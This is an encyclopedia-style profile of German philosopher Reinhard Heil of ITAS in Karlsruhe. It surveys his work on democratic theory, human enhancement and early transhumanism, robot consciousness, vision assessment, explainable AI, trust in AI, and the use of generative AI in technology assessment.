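# Reinhard Heil, philosopher and technology assessment researcher: career and work

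## Training, institute and career

Reinhard Heil is a German philosopher who studies how new technologies affect society. He works at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). He began with democratic theory and later wrote about human enhancement through technology, visions of the future and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). At ITAS he led a project on public trust in AI and a federally funded one on whether AI could escape human control.

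Heil is a *wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, the usual German term for a salaried researcher below the rank of professor. He runs projects, writes articles, often with colleagues, and speaks at conferences. In May 2026 he and two co-authors presented a paper in Graz on what generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound) would need in order to learn implicit knowledge, the know-how that people have but can't spell out. In September he was one of eight authors of a talk in Regensburg on AI as mirror, colleague and rival in their own profession. Both talks are listed on the ITAS staff page of Clemens Ackerl, a regular co-author.

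The work also includes talks to people outside research. ITAS's page for the trust project, *Social trust in learning systems*, lists two introductions to AI at a school in Mühlacker on one day in October 2022, an evening at the Munich adult education centre a year later, and a visit to a chamber of commerce working group in 2024. ITAS gives no authors for these entries, so the list does not show which talks Heil gave.

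### What technology assessment is

Technology assessment (TA) is research into the possible consequences of technologies, meant to inform parliaments, ministries and the public. The US Congress set up the first parliamentary TA office in 1972 to avoid relying on the government's experts, and closed it in 1995. By then several European parliaments had copied the idea.

ITAS researchers helped write *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, a 2021 study for the European Parliament. Deepfakes are images, sound or video that AI has generated or altered so that real people seem to say or do things they never did. The study first describes what the technology could already do and where it was heading. It then sorts the possible harms into psychological ones (a faked sexual video used for bullying), financial ones (a cloned voice that orders a bank transfer) and societal ones (a forged statement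 by a candidate just before an election). It also reviews existing and planned European law for gaps. It ends with policy options for the Parliament to choose from, grouped by where a rule could apply: the technology itself, the making of a deepfake, its circulation, the person it targets, and the audience.

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty built into technology assessment. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but knows little about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is embedded in firms, habits and infrastructure and is hard to change. Assessors therefore have to say something useful early, with little evidence, and much of their method (literature reviews, expert interviews, scenarios) helps them cope with that.

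Neutrality is also difficult. An office that serves a whole parliament cannot take one party's side, yet choosing which consequences to study is a value judgement. For example, a study of warehouse robots that counts only accidents would not help a trade union concerned about wages. Linda Nierling, who heads Heil's research group at the institute, edited a volume on this problem in 2020, according to her publication list in ITAS's *Dr. Linda Nierling*. Its German title translates as "The neutral normativity of technology assessment".

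### The institute and the people it advises

Through KIT, ITAS is part of the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest organisation of public research centres. ITAS has twelve research groups, whose many subjects include radioactive waste, the bioeconomy, mobility, the philosophy of engineering and AI.

The institute also advises politicians, as Michael Decker outlined in slides from 2023. ITAS runs the Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag, the German federal parliament. It coordinates the European Technology Assessment Group, a group of eight institutions through which ITAS says it works for the European Parliament. It also advises the federal research ministry and other federal and regional ministries.

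Philosophers are not unusual in this setting. Armin Grunwald, who took charge of ITAS in 1999 and of the Bundestag office in 2002, qualified as a university teacher in philosophy and has held a chair at KIT's philosophy institute since 2007, according to DeGEval's CV, *Prof. Dr. Armin Grunwald*. Philosophers can be useful in technology assessment because many of its disputes depend on how concepts are understood. For instance, whether people should trust an AI system depends partly on whether a machine is the kind of thing one can trust.

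### From Darmstadt to Karlsruhe

The best source for Heil's education is *Heil, Reinhard*, his entry in IxTheo, a bibliography of theology and religious studies. The entry contains an authority record, which librarians use to tell apart authors of the same name. According to this record, he studied philosophy, sociology and literature at the Technical University of Darmstadt and holds an M.A. It lists his research fields as contemporary political philosophy, the social relations of science, interdisciplinary studies of nanotechnology, and the philosophy of technology.

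The same record gives his occupation as *Hochschullehrer*, which the English version of the page translates as "Professor". This translation probably overstates his position. The German word can cover university teachers more broadly, and the contact table in ITAS's *Research group “Digital Technologies and Societal Change” (DigIT)* lists him only as "M.A.", where a doctorate or a chair would normally appear. The record also lists the Darmstadt university as an affiliation alongside ITAS, without describing the connection. He may have taught there, which would explain *Hochschullehrer*, but that is a guess.

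IxTheo gives no dates for his studies, his degree or his start at ITAS, and it lists no earlier posts. He was publishing with ITAS researchers by 2015, but it is unclear how long he had been in Karlsruhe by then or what work he did before.

### Political philosophy

Earlier in his career, in 2006, Heil and the philosopher Andreas Hetzel co-edited *Die unendliche Aufgabe* ("The Infinite Task"), a collection of essays on the criticism and prospects of democratic theory. They copy-edited and typeset the 288-page book themselves, and the Bielefeld publisher transcript released it. It is now free to read online.

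According to its abstract, *Die unendliche Aufgabe* centres on what makes democracy possible and what moves people to take part in it. The contributors look for ways to democratise society as a whole, not just reform its parliaments. The editors' joint introduction deals with radical democracy, a current of thought best known from the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe. Radical democrats start from the premise that nothing outside politics, whether God, nature, reason or the laws of history, can permanently settle who "the people" are and what they want. They argue that every answer leaves someone out, and those left out can contest it. They therefore see conflict as a normal condition of democracy and think a society without it would no longer be democratic. Jürgen Habermas and others who hold the rival view hope that citizens can reach reasoned agreement by arguing under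 fair conditions. Radical democrats reply that such agreements tend to hide who loses from them. Their critics answer that without shared standards, people cannot tell a just demand from an unjust one.

Heil's own chapter in the book on radical democracy is about the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, one of the movement's harshest critics from the left. Žižek was at first close to Laclau, but by 2000 he was accusing Laclau of fighting over identities and recognition while leaving capitalism alone.

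His earlier field and technology assessment both concern who gets to decide about matters that affect everyone, and on what authority, though the connection is easy to overstate. A parliament that asks for a study of deepfakes is trying to keep a decision in public hands that would otherwise fall to software companies. The earlier subject is also still present in his research group, where ITAS lists "Digital democracy" first among the topics.

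Judging by his later titles, Heil's own subjects have changed considerably. The three newest publications that IxTheo lists for him concern human enhancement, the attribution of consciousness to robots, and the human being as an object of design in early transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. His colleague Christopher Coenen works on the same history of ideas. Coenen heads another ITAS group and, according to ITAS's *Dipl.-Pol. Christopher Coenen*, is lead editor of the journal *NanoEthics*.

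### Technology assessment and responsible innovation

In 2015 Heil published a short chapter with Ulrich Dewald, Torsten Fleischer, Julia Hahn, Jutta Jahnel and Stefanie Seitz on how technology assessment relates to "responsible research and innovation" (RRI). RRI is the idea that scientists, companies, public bodies and citizens should work together while a technology is still taking shape, so that the result fits society's values and needs. The term came into wide use through the European Commission, which built it into its research funding programme for 2014 to 2020.

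Much of this sounded familiar to people in technology assessment, who also tried to look ahead and involve those whom a technology would affect. The two approaches differ mainly in who has to act. A classic assessment is done outside the laboratory for a parliament or a ministry, which may then make rules. Under RRI, researchers and firms have a duty to change course themselves as they work.

That left institutes like ITAS with a practical problem as well as a conceptual one. They could supply RRI and apply for the money if it was technology assessment under a new name, but it might push them aside if it was a rival. They might also join development projects as partners, but that carried a risk to their standing, because an adviser who has helped shape a product is badly placed to judge it afterwards as an outsider.

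The chapter is six pages long, which is enough to sort out concepts but not to present much evidence. It has six authors, so readers can't attribute any particular sentence to Heil. His name comes first and the other five follow alphabetically, which usually means that the first author did most of the work.

ITAS still works on the question, and now lists "Integration of social aspects into technology design processes" among the aims of Heil's group. This is close to the RRI programme, though it does not use the name. Nierling and others at ITAS have tried it in a "real-world laboratory" where the public could meet AI in the form of humanoid robots. The title of a 2023 talk on the laboratory, which ITAS lists among her publications, refers to holding the tension between technological pathways and societal needs, so the partnership was evidently not comfortable.

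### The research group

Heil now works in the group "Digital Technologies and Societal Change". Its members study how digital technologies and social change affect each other, with AI and the world of work as main examples. They use social science and digital methods and involve the people affected. ITAS names Nierling, an environmental scientist by training who has been at the institute since 2005, as head of the group. The group's contact table lists Heil, but ITAS assigns him no special function in it.

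Project roles are separate from rank at the institute. Heil led the trust project, which ran from 2020 to 2025 on the institute's basic funding, and Nierling was a member of his team. ITAS also lists Fleischer and Jahnel, Heil's co-authors in 2015, as members, so their partnership with him goes back at least a decade.

Two younger colleagues, Jascha Bareis and Clemens Ackerl, matter most for Heil's recent work on AI. Bareis took a master's degree in political theory at Frankfurt and Darmstadt, which included democratic theory, according to ITAS's *Dr. Jascha Bareis*. He shares part of Heil's background, including one of his universities. Ackerl studied communication and then science and technology studies in Vienna, and joined ITAS in 2022. ITAS lists a 2026 journal article by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, in that order, on existential risks from AI, which are risks that threaten humanity's survival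 or would permanently limit its development.

### Posts and projects by date

| Date | Post or project | Heil's role | Main collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates unknown | Philosophy, sociology and literature at TU Darmstadt | Student; degree of M.A. | |
| 2006 | *Die unendliche Aufgabe*, essays on democratic theory | Co-editor, co-author of the introduction, author of a chapter | Andreas Hetzel |
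| Starting date unknown | ITAS, Karlsruhe | Research associate | |
| 2015 | Chapter on technology assessment and responsible innovation | First of six authors | Ulrich Dewald, Torsten Fleischer, Julia Hahn, Jutta Jahnel, Stefanie Seitz |
| 2020–2025 | "Social trust in learning systems" | Project leader | Jutta Jahnel, Torsten Fleischer, Linda Nierling, Jascha Bareis, Clemens Ackerl |
| Publications 2025–2026 | "Uncontrollable artificial intelligence: An existential risk?" | Project leader and co-author | Clemens Ackerl, Jascha Bareis |
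| Current | Research group "Digital Technologies and Societal Change" | Member | Linda Nierling (head), Jascha Bareis, Clemens Ackerl |

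## Human enhancement, genomics and visions of the future

Before AI became his main subject, Heil spent about a decade on human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities beyond what health requires. He worked mostly as a historian of ideas, comparing what scientists of the 1920s wrote about redesigned humans with what transhumanists want now. At ITAS he also helped develop vision assessment, a way of studying how images of the future affect the present.

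### Working with Christopher Coenen

Heil's main partner in this work was Christopher Coenen, a political scientist and the editor of *NanoEthics*. According to ITAS, Coenen joined the institute in 2002 and first worked in its office at the Bundestag. His research group now studies health and the growing role of technology in life. He is particularly interested in the left-wing origins of transhumanism and lectured on them in Shanghai in November 2025.

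In March 2009 the two men helped run a workshop at the Technical University of Darmstadt on visions of improved humans from about 1880 to 1950. It led to a collection of essays, *Die Debatte über »Human Enhancement«* ("The debate on human enhancement"; Coenen, Gammel and colleagues, 2010), which Heil edited with Coenen, Stefan Gammel and Andreas Woyke. The publisher's notes list him at Darmstadt's "nanobüro" at the time, which helps explain why librarians include nanotechnology among his fields. By May 2013 he was giving ITAS as his address, so he must have moved to Karlsruhe in between.

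The editors thought most participants in the debate about human enhancement treated enhancement as a new ethical problem and ignored its history. In their view, the debate had spread from medical ethics into research policy, and since about 2000 radical hopes such as a cure for ageing had moved from the fringe into the mainstream. They also distrusted the term "human enhancement" because it covers very different kinds of research, which people then discuss as if they were one thing.

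Heil and Coenen wrote an article together in 2013. With 21 others, they also wrote *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures* (2019), a discussion paper on how technology assessment should handle imagined futures. Its first author is their ITAS colleague Andreas Lösch.

### The early transhumanists

Heil's own chapter in the 2010 book discusses three British scientists: the physicist J. D. Bernal, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the biologist Julian Huxley. He argues that today's debate largely repeats what they worked out between the world wars. In Coenen and colleagues' summary, little has changed except society and the available technologies. Heil calls the hopes of both generations "Baconian", after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who four centuries ago expected science to give humans power over nature.

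Heil and Coenen (2013), in *Zukünfte menschlicher Natur* ("Futures of human nature"), separate two traditions that are easy to confuse. The first is eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. When birth rates fell in the 19th century, fear of overpopulation gave way to fear of dying out. Many people worried even more that the poor were having larger families than the well-off. Eugenicists urged the middle and upper classes to have more children, and called for the sterilisation or segregation of people they judged unfit. They accepted the limits of human biology and wanted to perfect human beings rather than create a different kind of being.

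The second tradition, which Heil and Coenen call techno-futurism, aimed to leave the human body behind. In 1872 the explorer Winwood Reade predicted that science would one day transform the bodies we now "wear". H. G. Wells told the Royal Institution in 1902 that evolution would hardly stop with humans. Neither said much about how these changes would happen.

In his 1929 essay *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal imagined future humans who develop outside the womb and have up to 120 years for dancing, poetry and sex. After that, each person becomes a brain in a cylinder with artificial limbs and senses. Electrical connections join the brains into "compound minds", which can live indefinitely because new brains take over the memories of dying ones. Artificial parts gradually replace the remaining tissue, and the new beings set out to conquer space. Those who prefer the old life stay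 behind in a "human zoo", secretly supervised from above.

Heil and Coenen argue that today's transhumanists continue this programme without a break, though they reject the eugenicists' coercion. They have also dropped its politics. Bernal and Haldane were communists who wanted to change society as well as the body, whereas most transhumanists now leave it to individuals to decide what is best for themselves and their children.

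Heil returned to this contrast in a 2018 chapter, "Der Mensch als Designobjekt im frühen Transhumanismus und Techno-Futurismus" ("The human being as an object of design in early transhumanism and techno-futurism"). He reads Bernal and Huxley alongside the futurist Fereidoun M. Esfandiary and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. According to the editors' summary in *Designobjekt Mensch* (Göcke and Meier-Hamidi 2018), he finds that the earlier debate critically examined society as a whole, while today's often aims only at the individual's well-being within society as it is.

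If Heil is right, the usual ethical debate leaves out some of the most important options. For example, it covers whether students may take pills to concentrate, but not whether universities should reduce the pressure on them. Heil and Coenen see the controversy as a stand-in for an argument about capitalism and its demand for ever higher performance. They also point out, awkwardly for their own field, that technology assessment partly descends from the technocratic optimism it now examines, because Wells, Haldane, Huxley and Bernal were also pioneers of forecasting and research policy.

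The old texts and the new ones are strikingly similar, but it is less certain that the new ones descend from the old. Heil and Coenen write that Bernal's admirers in science and science fiction passed his ideas on more or less indirectly, but they don't trace how in the article. They also concede that it is problematic to speak of "predecessors", since each generation wrote under different conditions. The age of an idea is also no evidence against it, since people dreamed of flying long before anyone built an aeroplane.

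### What counts as enhancement

In *Die Verbesserung des Menschen* ("The improvement of the human being"), Heil (2019) sets out his views for readers of a pastoral theology journal. He first distinguishes two meanings of enhancement. In the narrow sense, it raises abilities beyond their "natural" level or adds new ones. In the broad sense, which supporters of enhancement tend to prefer, it includes any attempt to overcome the body's present limits, even cosmetic surgery and fertility treatment.

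The broad definition can be used to argue that enhancement continues what humans have always done with technology, and that critics such as Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas are therefore wrong to see it as a threat to the foundations of society. Heil accepts only part of this argument. If it is human nature to reshape one's body and surroundings, nobody can cite human nature as an argument against doing so, but it doesn't follow that every intervention is harmless. Each technology still needs its own assessment, and a definition that covers nearly everything doesn't help much with that.

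Little enhancement exists yet under the narrow definition. Students who take Ritalin or modafinil may get through more work, but they stay within the normal human range, and Heil notes that the benefit to healthy people is doubtful. A cochlear implant mostly restores lost hearing but can also extend it in some respects, which blurs the line between restoration and enhancement. His clearest examples come from sport, where blood doping with the hormone EPO produces blood values that no training could. Heil's classification depends on a natural limit, a term he puts in quotation marks.

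He then turns to "postbiology", the hope of replacing the human body or even the human species. One version is mind uploading, the transfer of a person's consciousness to a computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a machine that removes the brain layer by layer, records its structure and runs a copy. Heil points out that such plans assume that consciousness is nothing more than information and that it is located in the brain. In another version, machines take humanity's place. The mathematician I. J. Good expected in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be humanity's last invention, because it would trigger an explosion of intelligence. The author Ray Kurzweil is certain that this will happen.

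Heil dismisses the question of whether conscious AIs could take over the world or replace humans as academic in the rather bad sense of the word, and writes that it distracts from problems with the AI that already exists. He concludes that people should discuss a technology's consequences only if it has some likelihood of becoming real. This is sensible advice to a parliament with limited time, but he doesn't explain who should estimate the likelihood, or how. His own priorities on AI evidently shifted, since he later led a project on a question close to the one he dismisses here.

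### Consciousness in robots

In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a human face. Heil, Wadephul and Wendland (2019) use this case in *Robotik und die Zuschreibung von Bewusstsein* ("Robotics and the ascription of consciousness") to ask what people mean when they call a machine conscious. The essay is part of a federally funded project on the suspicion that consciousness might be emerging in AI.

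They distinguish six meanings: being awake, paying attention, being in a conscious state, feeling something, acting on purpose, and being aware of one's own thoughts and sensations. They say that, from a purely technical standpoint, engineers can imitate all but the last. Engineers then speak of machines that "see" or "intend" and don't worry about the gap between imitation and experience. Most other people have the last meaning in mind, so the two sides are discussing different things.

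The authors also surveyed attempts to build conscious machines and found five main approaches. Some developers copy a single ability, such as finding a way around obstacles, and call the result consciousness, a standard that a robot vacuum cleaner already partly meets. A second group looks for the brain processes that produce consciousness in order to rebuild them, and a third designs brain-like hardware that uses quantum effects. The makers of robots like Sophia rely on appearance and behaviour to suggest that the robots have an inner life. The last group can only wait for consciousness to emerge from complexity or to enter the machine from outside.

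The authors conclude that in all these cases people are projecting onto machines a property the machines do not have. They draw on the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who think it is a mistake even to say that the brain is conscious, because only the whole living person is. If they are right, a rebuilt brain would not be conscious either.

The warning about loose language is convincing, but the argument has gaps. Bennett and Hacker's view is controversial, and the essay does not discuss the objections from the philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle. The authors also say that nobody knows whether robots could become conscious, which is hard to reconcile with their certainty about current ones. Their dividing line is also odd, because if a program can imitate feeling, it is not obvious why it couldn't imitate self-awareness by reporting on its own states.

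### AI in human genomics

Heil also worked on AI in genomics, the study of a person's entire DNA, where the technology was already in use. He is the first author of "Artificial intelligence in human genomics and biomedicine", a seven-page article from 2021 written with Nils Heyen, Martina Baumann and others. According to its subtitle, it covers the field's dynamics, opportunities and challenges. Fraunhofer ISI's *Publications by Dr. Nils B. Heyen* also lists a German policy brief from the same year, by Harald König, Heyen, Heil and others, on the potential of AI in genomic medicine and the need for action. Fraunhofer ISI, an innovation research institute in Karlsruhe, published the brief jointly with ITAS.

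AI is attractive in this field because a human genome contains about three billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, far too many for people to search by eye. Learning systems can find variants that often occur together with a disease, but such a variant may not cause the disease and may only lie close to the one that does. This matters in drug development because a drug has to act on a cause.

### Vision assessment

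In 2013, Heil and Coenen called for a "vision assessment" of human enhancement. Armin Grunwald, the head of ITAS, had introduced the approach at the institute, and a group of researchers has been developing it since 2012. Frey, Dobroc and colleagues (2022) present its theory in *Vision Assessment*. Heil is the first of the introduction's six authors, while colleagues wrote the chapters that develop the method.

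A vision, in this sense, is an image of a future that technology has helped to change. The introduction quotes several. One, from a 1999 US government text, is that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, would change how people make almost everything. The programmer Richard Stallman saw free software as a step towards a world where necessary tasks take ten hours a week. Unlike the scenarios and roadmaps that planners draw up, visions are not usually meant to help with decisions, and they are vague enough for people to interpret them differently.

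There is no standard procedure, but the work has a recognisable order. Researchers first examine the content: what the vision assumes about technical possibilities, and which values it takes for granted. Then they look at how people use it in politics, science and the media. In the newer form of the method, which grew out of a project that ITAS began in 2014, they also observe its use in practice and look for four functions:

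- It links the future to the present, so that people judge today's choices by a future they imagine.
- It gives people with different interests something to talk about.
- It helps them cooperate. In trials of smart electricity grids, a shared vision gave very different participants a common point of reference.
- It motivates them, as in FabLabs, open workshops with digital tools.

These observations show how a vision works. Lösch argues in his chapter that researchers also have to study the political, economic and technical conditions around a vision to explain why one succeeds and another doesn't. Finally, they feed their results back into the public debate.

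The group's main example is the nanorobot, a microscopic machine that acts on its own and makes copies of itself. In an ordinary assessment, researchers would ask whether anyone could build one and what damage it might do, but the idea was too vague and too futuristic for a useful answer. In vision assessment, they study the idea's effects instead. Because the image was so open, scientists, investors, politicians and journalists could each interpret it in their own way, and it gave them a common subject when they argued about the promise and dangers of nanotechnology. Those arguments influenced funding, investment and public acceptance, whether or not people took the robots literally. The analysis describes the vision's assumptions and effects rather than making a forecast.

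One objection is that a government also wants to know whether the vision will come true. Frey and colleagues reply that a realistic check against current research is indispensable but can't show how a vision influences society. Well-founded doubts may or may not weaken that influence. This answer is fair as long as someone carries out the check. It is less satisfying for visions of catastrophe, such as the existential risks from AI to which Heil later turned, because the right response then depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is.

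The method is also hard to reconcile with the neutrality that parliaments expect of their advisers. Heil and his co-authors acknowledge that anyone who analyses visions also helps to shape them, and they call their work an intervention. They want to make debates about the future more democratic, because business associations and consultants can promote their visions far more effectively than citizens' groups can. *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, a 2025 paper from outside the group on matching ethical methods to a technology's maturity, similarly counts vision assessment among the approaches that show who has the power to shape a technology's future and who has to live with the results.

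## Trust in AI and the effects of generative AI

From 2020 to 2025, Heil led "Social trust in learning systems", the ITAS project on public trust in AI. "Learning systems" is the institute's term for software that developers train on data, which includes most of today's AI. In the same years, he wrote about what explanation algorithms can do, and about chatbots and whether technology assessors should use them.

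### The trust project

Besides Heil's regular colleagues, ITAS lists Elena Fantino as a team member, and Leonie Seng, Pascal Vetter and Christian Wadephul as members for shorter periods. Wadephul co-wrote the essay on robot consciousness.

In the first phase, from 2020 to 2022, the team was supposed to develop a common view of subjects that researchers at the institute had been studying separately: self-driving cars, automated work, explainable AI and attacks that trick AI systems. It was also supposed to work more closely with KIT's computer scientists. In the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, the team concentrated on trust in the institutions that regulate AI, the role of trust when people encounter false information, and automation at work, in transport and in the energy supply.

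Trust in AI also involves institutions, because hardly anyone can check an AI system personally. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't inspect the software and has to rely on the manufacturer, the authority that licensed the car and the courts that would award damages after a crash. AI can also affect trust in institutions, since a licensed car that keeps crashing will damage the authority's reputation. ITAS therefore treats trust in AI as something that many actors and political events influence. It thought the EU's efforts to regulate AI still lacked clear concepts and evidence on trust.

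This is more realistic than asking people whether they trust "AI", but the answers are harder to interpret, because someone who says yes may mean that they trust a company or a government. Researchers studying trust also have to ask when a system deserves it, because people who trust a bad system are worse off than people who don't. Bareis examined what ties trust to AI in "The trustification of AI" (2024), an article that ITAS lists as his alone.

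### What explainable AI can explain

Heil had already tried to demystify AI in *Künstliche Intelligenz/Maschinelles Lernen* ("Artificial intelligence/machine learning"), an entry for a handbook on the ethics of technology (Heil, 2021). He asks what readers need to know about the technology before they can judge it ethically, and traces the much-discussed "power of algorithms" to a combination of several developments. Accounts of this kind usually mention large collections of data and cheap computing power. If they are right, rules for algorithms alone will miss part of the problem, because it also matters who owns the data and the computers. The entry predates ChatGPT, so it does not cover what chatbots can do in late 2026.

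Explainable AI, a popular remedy for opaque software, is research on algorithms meant to make the results of other AI systems understandable. *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) examines what people can reasonably expect from it. Heil is the last of the four authors. Holger Trittenbach devised the article's central thought experiment and Moritz Renftle wrote the first draft, so the argument is at least as much theirs as his. An earlier version, *Explaining Any ML Model?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues), came out in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT.

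They start from an argument they find in much of the literature, that an AI model lacks "explainability", an algorithm supplies it, and the explanation creates trust. The last step is weak. A bank clerk who understands why a model rejected a loan can justify the decision to the customer, but the customer may remain unconvinced. People can also trust a system without an explanation, because it has worked well so far or because they respect those who recommend it.

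To find out what the algorithms do deliver, Renftle and colleagues imagine Alice, a curious person whose spam filter has just marked an email as spam. The developers gave a learning algorithm many emails that people had labelled "spam" or "no spam". The algorithm then searched a family of mathematical functions for the one that reproduced the labels with the fewest errors. Alice might have seven questions about the result:

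| Alice's question | What an answer requires | Do explanation algorithms supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the filter mark this email as spam? | An account of the training data and the developers' choices | No |
| How does the filter tell spam from other email? | A simple rule in terms she understands | Yes, if such a rule exists |
| What separates the two groups of emails in the training data? | Several simple rules that fit the data | Partly, as a side effect |
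| How does the filter work? | A description of the training procedure | No |
| Does it work like her old filter? | A comparison of two functions | No; for complex models the answer is almost always "no" anyway |
| Why does it disagree with her? | A comparison with her own reasoning | No; some disagreement is to be expected |
| What is spam? | A definition that people share | No |

Only the second question remains. In general terms, answering it means finding a simple function that behaves like the model and whose inputs people can interpret.

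A toy filter shows what an explanation algorithm computes, though the article itself contains no calculation. The filter checks for three signs of spam: the word "money", an unknown sender and many links. It marks an email as spam if at least two are present. Alice can't see this rule. An explanation algorithm runs all eight possible combinations through the filter and looks for a simpler rule that gives the same answers. The rule "spam if it contains 'money'" agrees with the filter in six of the eight cases. "Spam if it contains 'money' and at least one other sign is present" agrees in seven, and only the full rule agrees in all eight.

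Computer scientists call such a stand-in a surrogate model. Its fidelity is how often it agrees with the original, here 75%, 87.5% and 100%. A user has to decide how much fidelity to give up for a shorter rule. This hardly matters with three inputs, but for models with millions of adjustable numbers, a rule short enough to read may often be wrong. Renftle and colleagues call this the challenge of approximation.

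The other challenge is translation. A real filter may not receive anything as clear as "unknown sender", only a long list of numbers computed from the email. Researchers might discover by testing that one of those numbers rises whenever the word "money" appears, but another might correspond to nothing that people have a word for, and then nobody can translate it. Image recognition poses both challenges. A simple rule about the colours of individual pixels would be inaccurate, so an algorithm first has to translate pixels into shapes and objects, then look for a simple rule about those. The paper describes many methods for approximation and somewhat fewer for translation, and treats combining them as an open problem.

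Even a perfect surrogate leaves most of Alice's questions unanswered. She learns that the filter counts unknown senders against an email, but not why. Perhaps the people who labelled the training data disliked foreign newsletters. She also doesn't learn whether her email is really spam, or whether she should trust the filter, because a rule can describe a bad filter perfectly.

The table is less clear-cut than it looks. Renftle and colleagues take the "why" in Alice's first question to be about how the filter came into being, so they conclude that explanation algorithms don't answer it. But she may want to know what she would have to change. If her email came from an unknown sender and had few links, the toy filter would have let it through without the word "money", and some explanation algorithms find such changes. Renftle and colleagues mention this reading, but later count these methods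 as a form of approximation. Telling Alice to expect disagreement also helps little when she wants to know where she and the filter disagree. The seven questions come from philosophical reflection on one example, and no users were asked.

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides another kind of explanation. This doesn't solve the problem either, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

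### Language without knowledge

In April 2023 Heil spoke to a network of universities in Baden-Württemberg about what ChatGPT would mean for teaching. The published text, *Einige ethische Implikationen großer Sprachmodelle* (2023) ("Some ethical implications of large language models"), is the best short source for his own views on chatbots because he wrote it alone.

Heil begins by insisting that the large language model behind ChatGPT is not a "knowledge model". It has picked up statistical patterns in the words of its training texts and uses them to produce new text, rather than looking things up in a stored copy of Wikipedia. The text is normally good German or English, but it may not be true. Heil even writes that ChatGPT always produces fiction, which agrees with reality to a greater or lesser degree. His example is a law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of sexual harassment, citing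 a *Washington Post* article that did not exist.

From this he concludes that people should use language models as interfaces that translate between people and machines. When ChatGPT passes a sum to the calculation program Wolfram Alpha and puts the result into words, it does what a language model is good at. He blames the manufacturers for encouraging false expectations and then protecting themselves with a line of small print. Users then have to check the answers themselves, which requires them to know the subject already. They will also check less as the systems get better, a problem familiar from research on automation.

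Heil's contrast between language and knowledge is a useful warning, but he draws it too sharply. A model that has learned which words follow "The capital of France is" has in some sense stored a fact, even if the fact isn't written as a sentence anywhere in the model. And if we call every answer fiction, we can't use the word to distinguish the invented scandal from a correct account of photosynthesis.

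Heil said in 2023 that ChatGPT could not calculate, which was a reasonable description of the chatbot without extra tools. That is no longer true in late 2026, because the strongest models can solve advanced mathematical problems. But they still produce made-up answers, so his advice to check every output, at least for plausibility, remains sound.

Heil thought ChatGPT could help scientists who are not native speakers of English, who can pay several hundred dollars to have one article corrected. But it could also widen the gap between pupils, because those who already know more tend to gain more from new media. He thought academics produce fake papers and careless peer reviews because their careers depend on publications, and that ChatGPT only speeds this up. In his view, technology is almost never the sole cause of a social problem, though it may still need regulation.

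### Deepfakes, disinformation and democracy

Heil also warned in 2023 that interfaces become gatekeepers, because the company behind a chatbot decides which questions it will answer and what information it will withhold. He accepts that some filtering is necessary but objects that private firms do it out of sight and with too little democratic control. His early work on democratic theory dealt with similar concerns.

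Talks on AI and democracy make up a good part of the trust project's output. A talk in March 2023 presented deepfakes as a growing threat to the security of EU institutions. For October 2024, ITAS lists "Deepfakes und Demokratie", for a state civic education agency's online course, and a talk at a public "long night of democracy" in Starnberg. An evening event at the Protestant academy in Frankfurt in June 2025 dealt with detecting deepfakes.

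Heil may not have given all of these talks. Jahnel is at least as likely to have given the ones on deepfakes, since KIT (2021) quoted her as its expert when researchers presented their deepfake study to the European Parliament. Bareis's own list includes the two school talks in Mühlacker, so he gave those, alone or with a colleague. Heil's documented view is the general one in his 2023 text. Applied to disinformation, it would suggest looking at who profits from false stories and why people want to believe them, as well as at the software that makes them.

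### Generative AI as a tool for assessors

Technology assessors study generative AI and are also tempted to use it. Eppler and Heil (2025), in *Generative KI für TA* ("Generative AI for TA"), ask which parts of their work they can safely give to it. Wolfgang Eppler is a colleague at ITAS, and the paper belongs to a conference volume. Advice to a parliament has to be coherent, free of discrimination and open about its sources. The authors look for features of generative AI that stand in the way of this and that, in their view, will persist as the models improve. They announce at least eight such causes but set out seven:

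- Training data from the internet contain duplicates, contradictions and gaps that users can't see. A model can go wrong in situations that the data barely cover.
- Developers train models further to stop offensive or harmful answers, but this can overwrite what a model has learned or introduce new distortions.
- Nobody can predict whether a model will follow its training or the text that the user has typed in, even when the user is wrong.
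- A model learns in one long training run and gains no experience from its conversations. It lags behind society and depends on people to write new texts.
- It can't argue about what is true as a person can, because it takes no responsibility for its claims. The authors draw here on Habermas, the philosopher whose ideal of reasoned agreement radical democrats reject.
- It has no realistic model of the physical world. In videos from OpenAI's generator Sora, for instance, objects did not reliably stay in existence.
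- Its everyday reasoning is unreliable. A chatbot that fails an altered river-crossing puzzle has probably met the original in training and copied the solution.

Eppler and Heil then go through the steps of "horizon scanning", the search for new developments that the Bundestag's technology assessment office carries out. The first step is to collect and evaluate sources. AI tools can produce a literature review, but somebody has to check it for missing works, exaggerations and invented references. In the next steps, AI can help group the material and suggest ideas. Eppler and Heil expect the greatest benefit at the end, when researchers turn notes into prose, make slides or translate. Overall, they advise using generative AI for ideas and support, and never using its results unchecked.

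The advice is sensible, but the seven causes don't all support the claim that the problems are permanent. Three of them (the missing sense of responsibility, the missing world model and the poor reasoning) depend partly on another, that models don't keep learning. If developers solve that problem, the other three become less serious. Most of the evidence is from 2022 to 2024, and the passage on reasoning is the most outdated, because the best models of late 2026 reason much more reliably than the ones it describes.

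According to the abstract, the paper also includes solutions and notes on how feasible they are, but it contains neither. The slides for an earlier talk, Eppler and Heil's *Generative KI für TA*, did list solutions and their difficulties as a topic.

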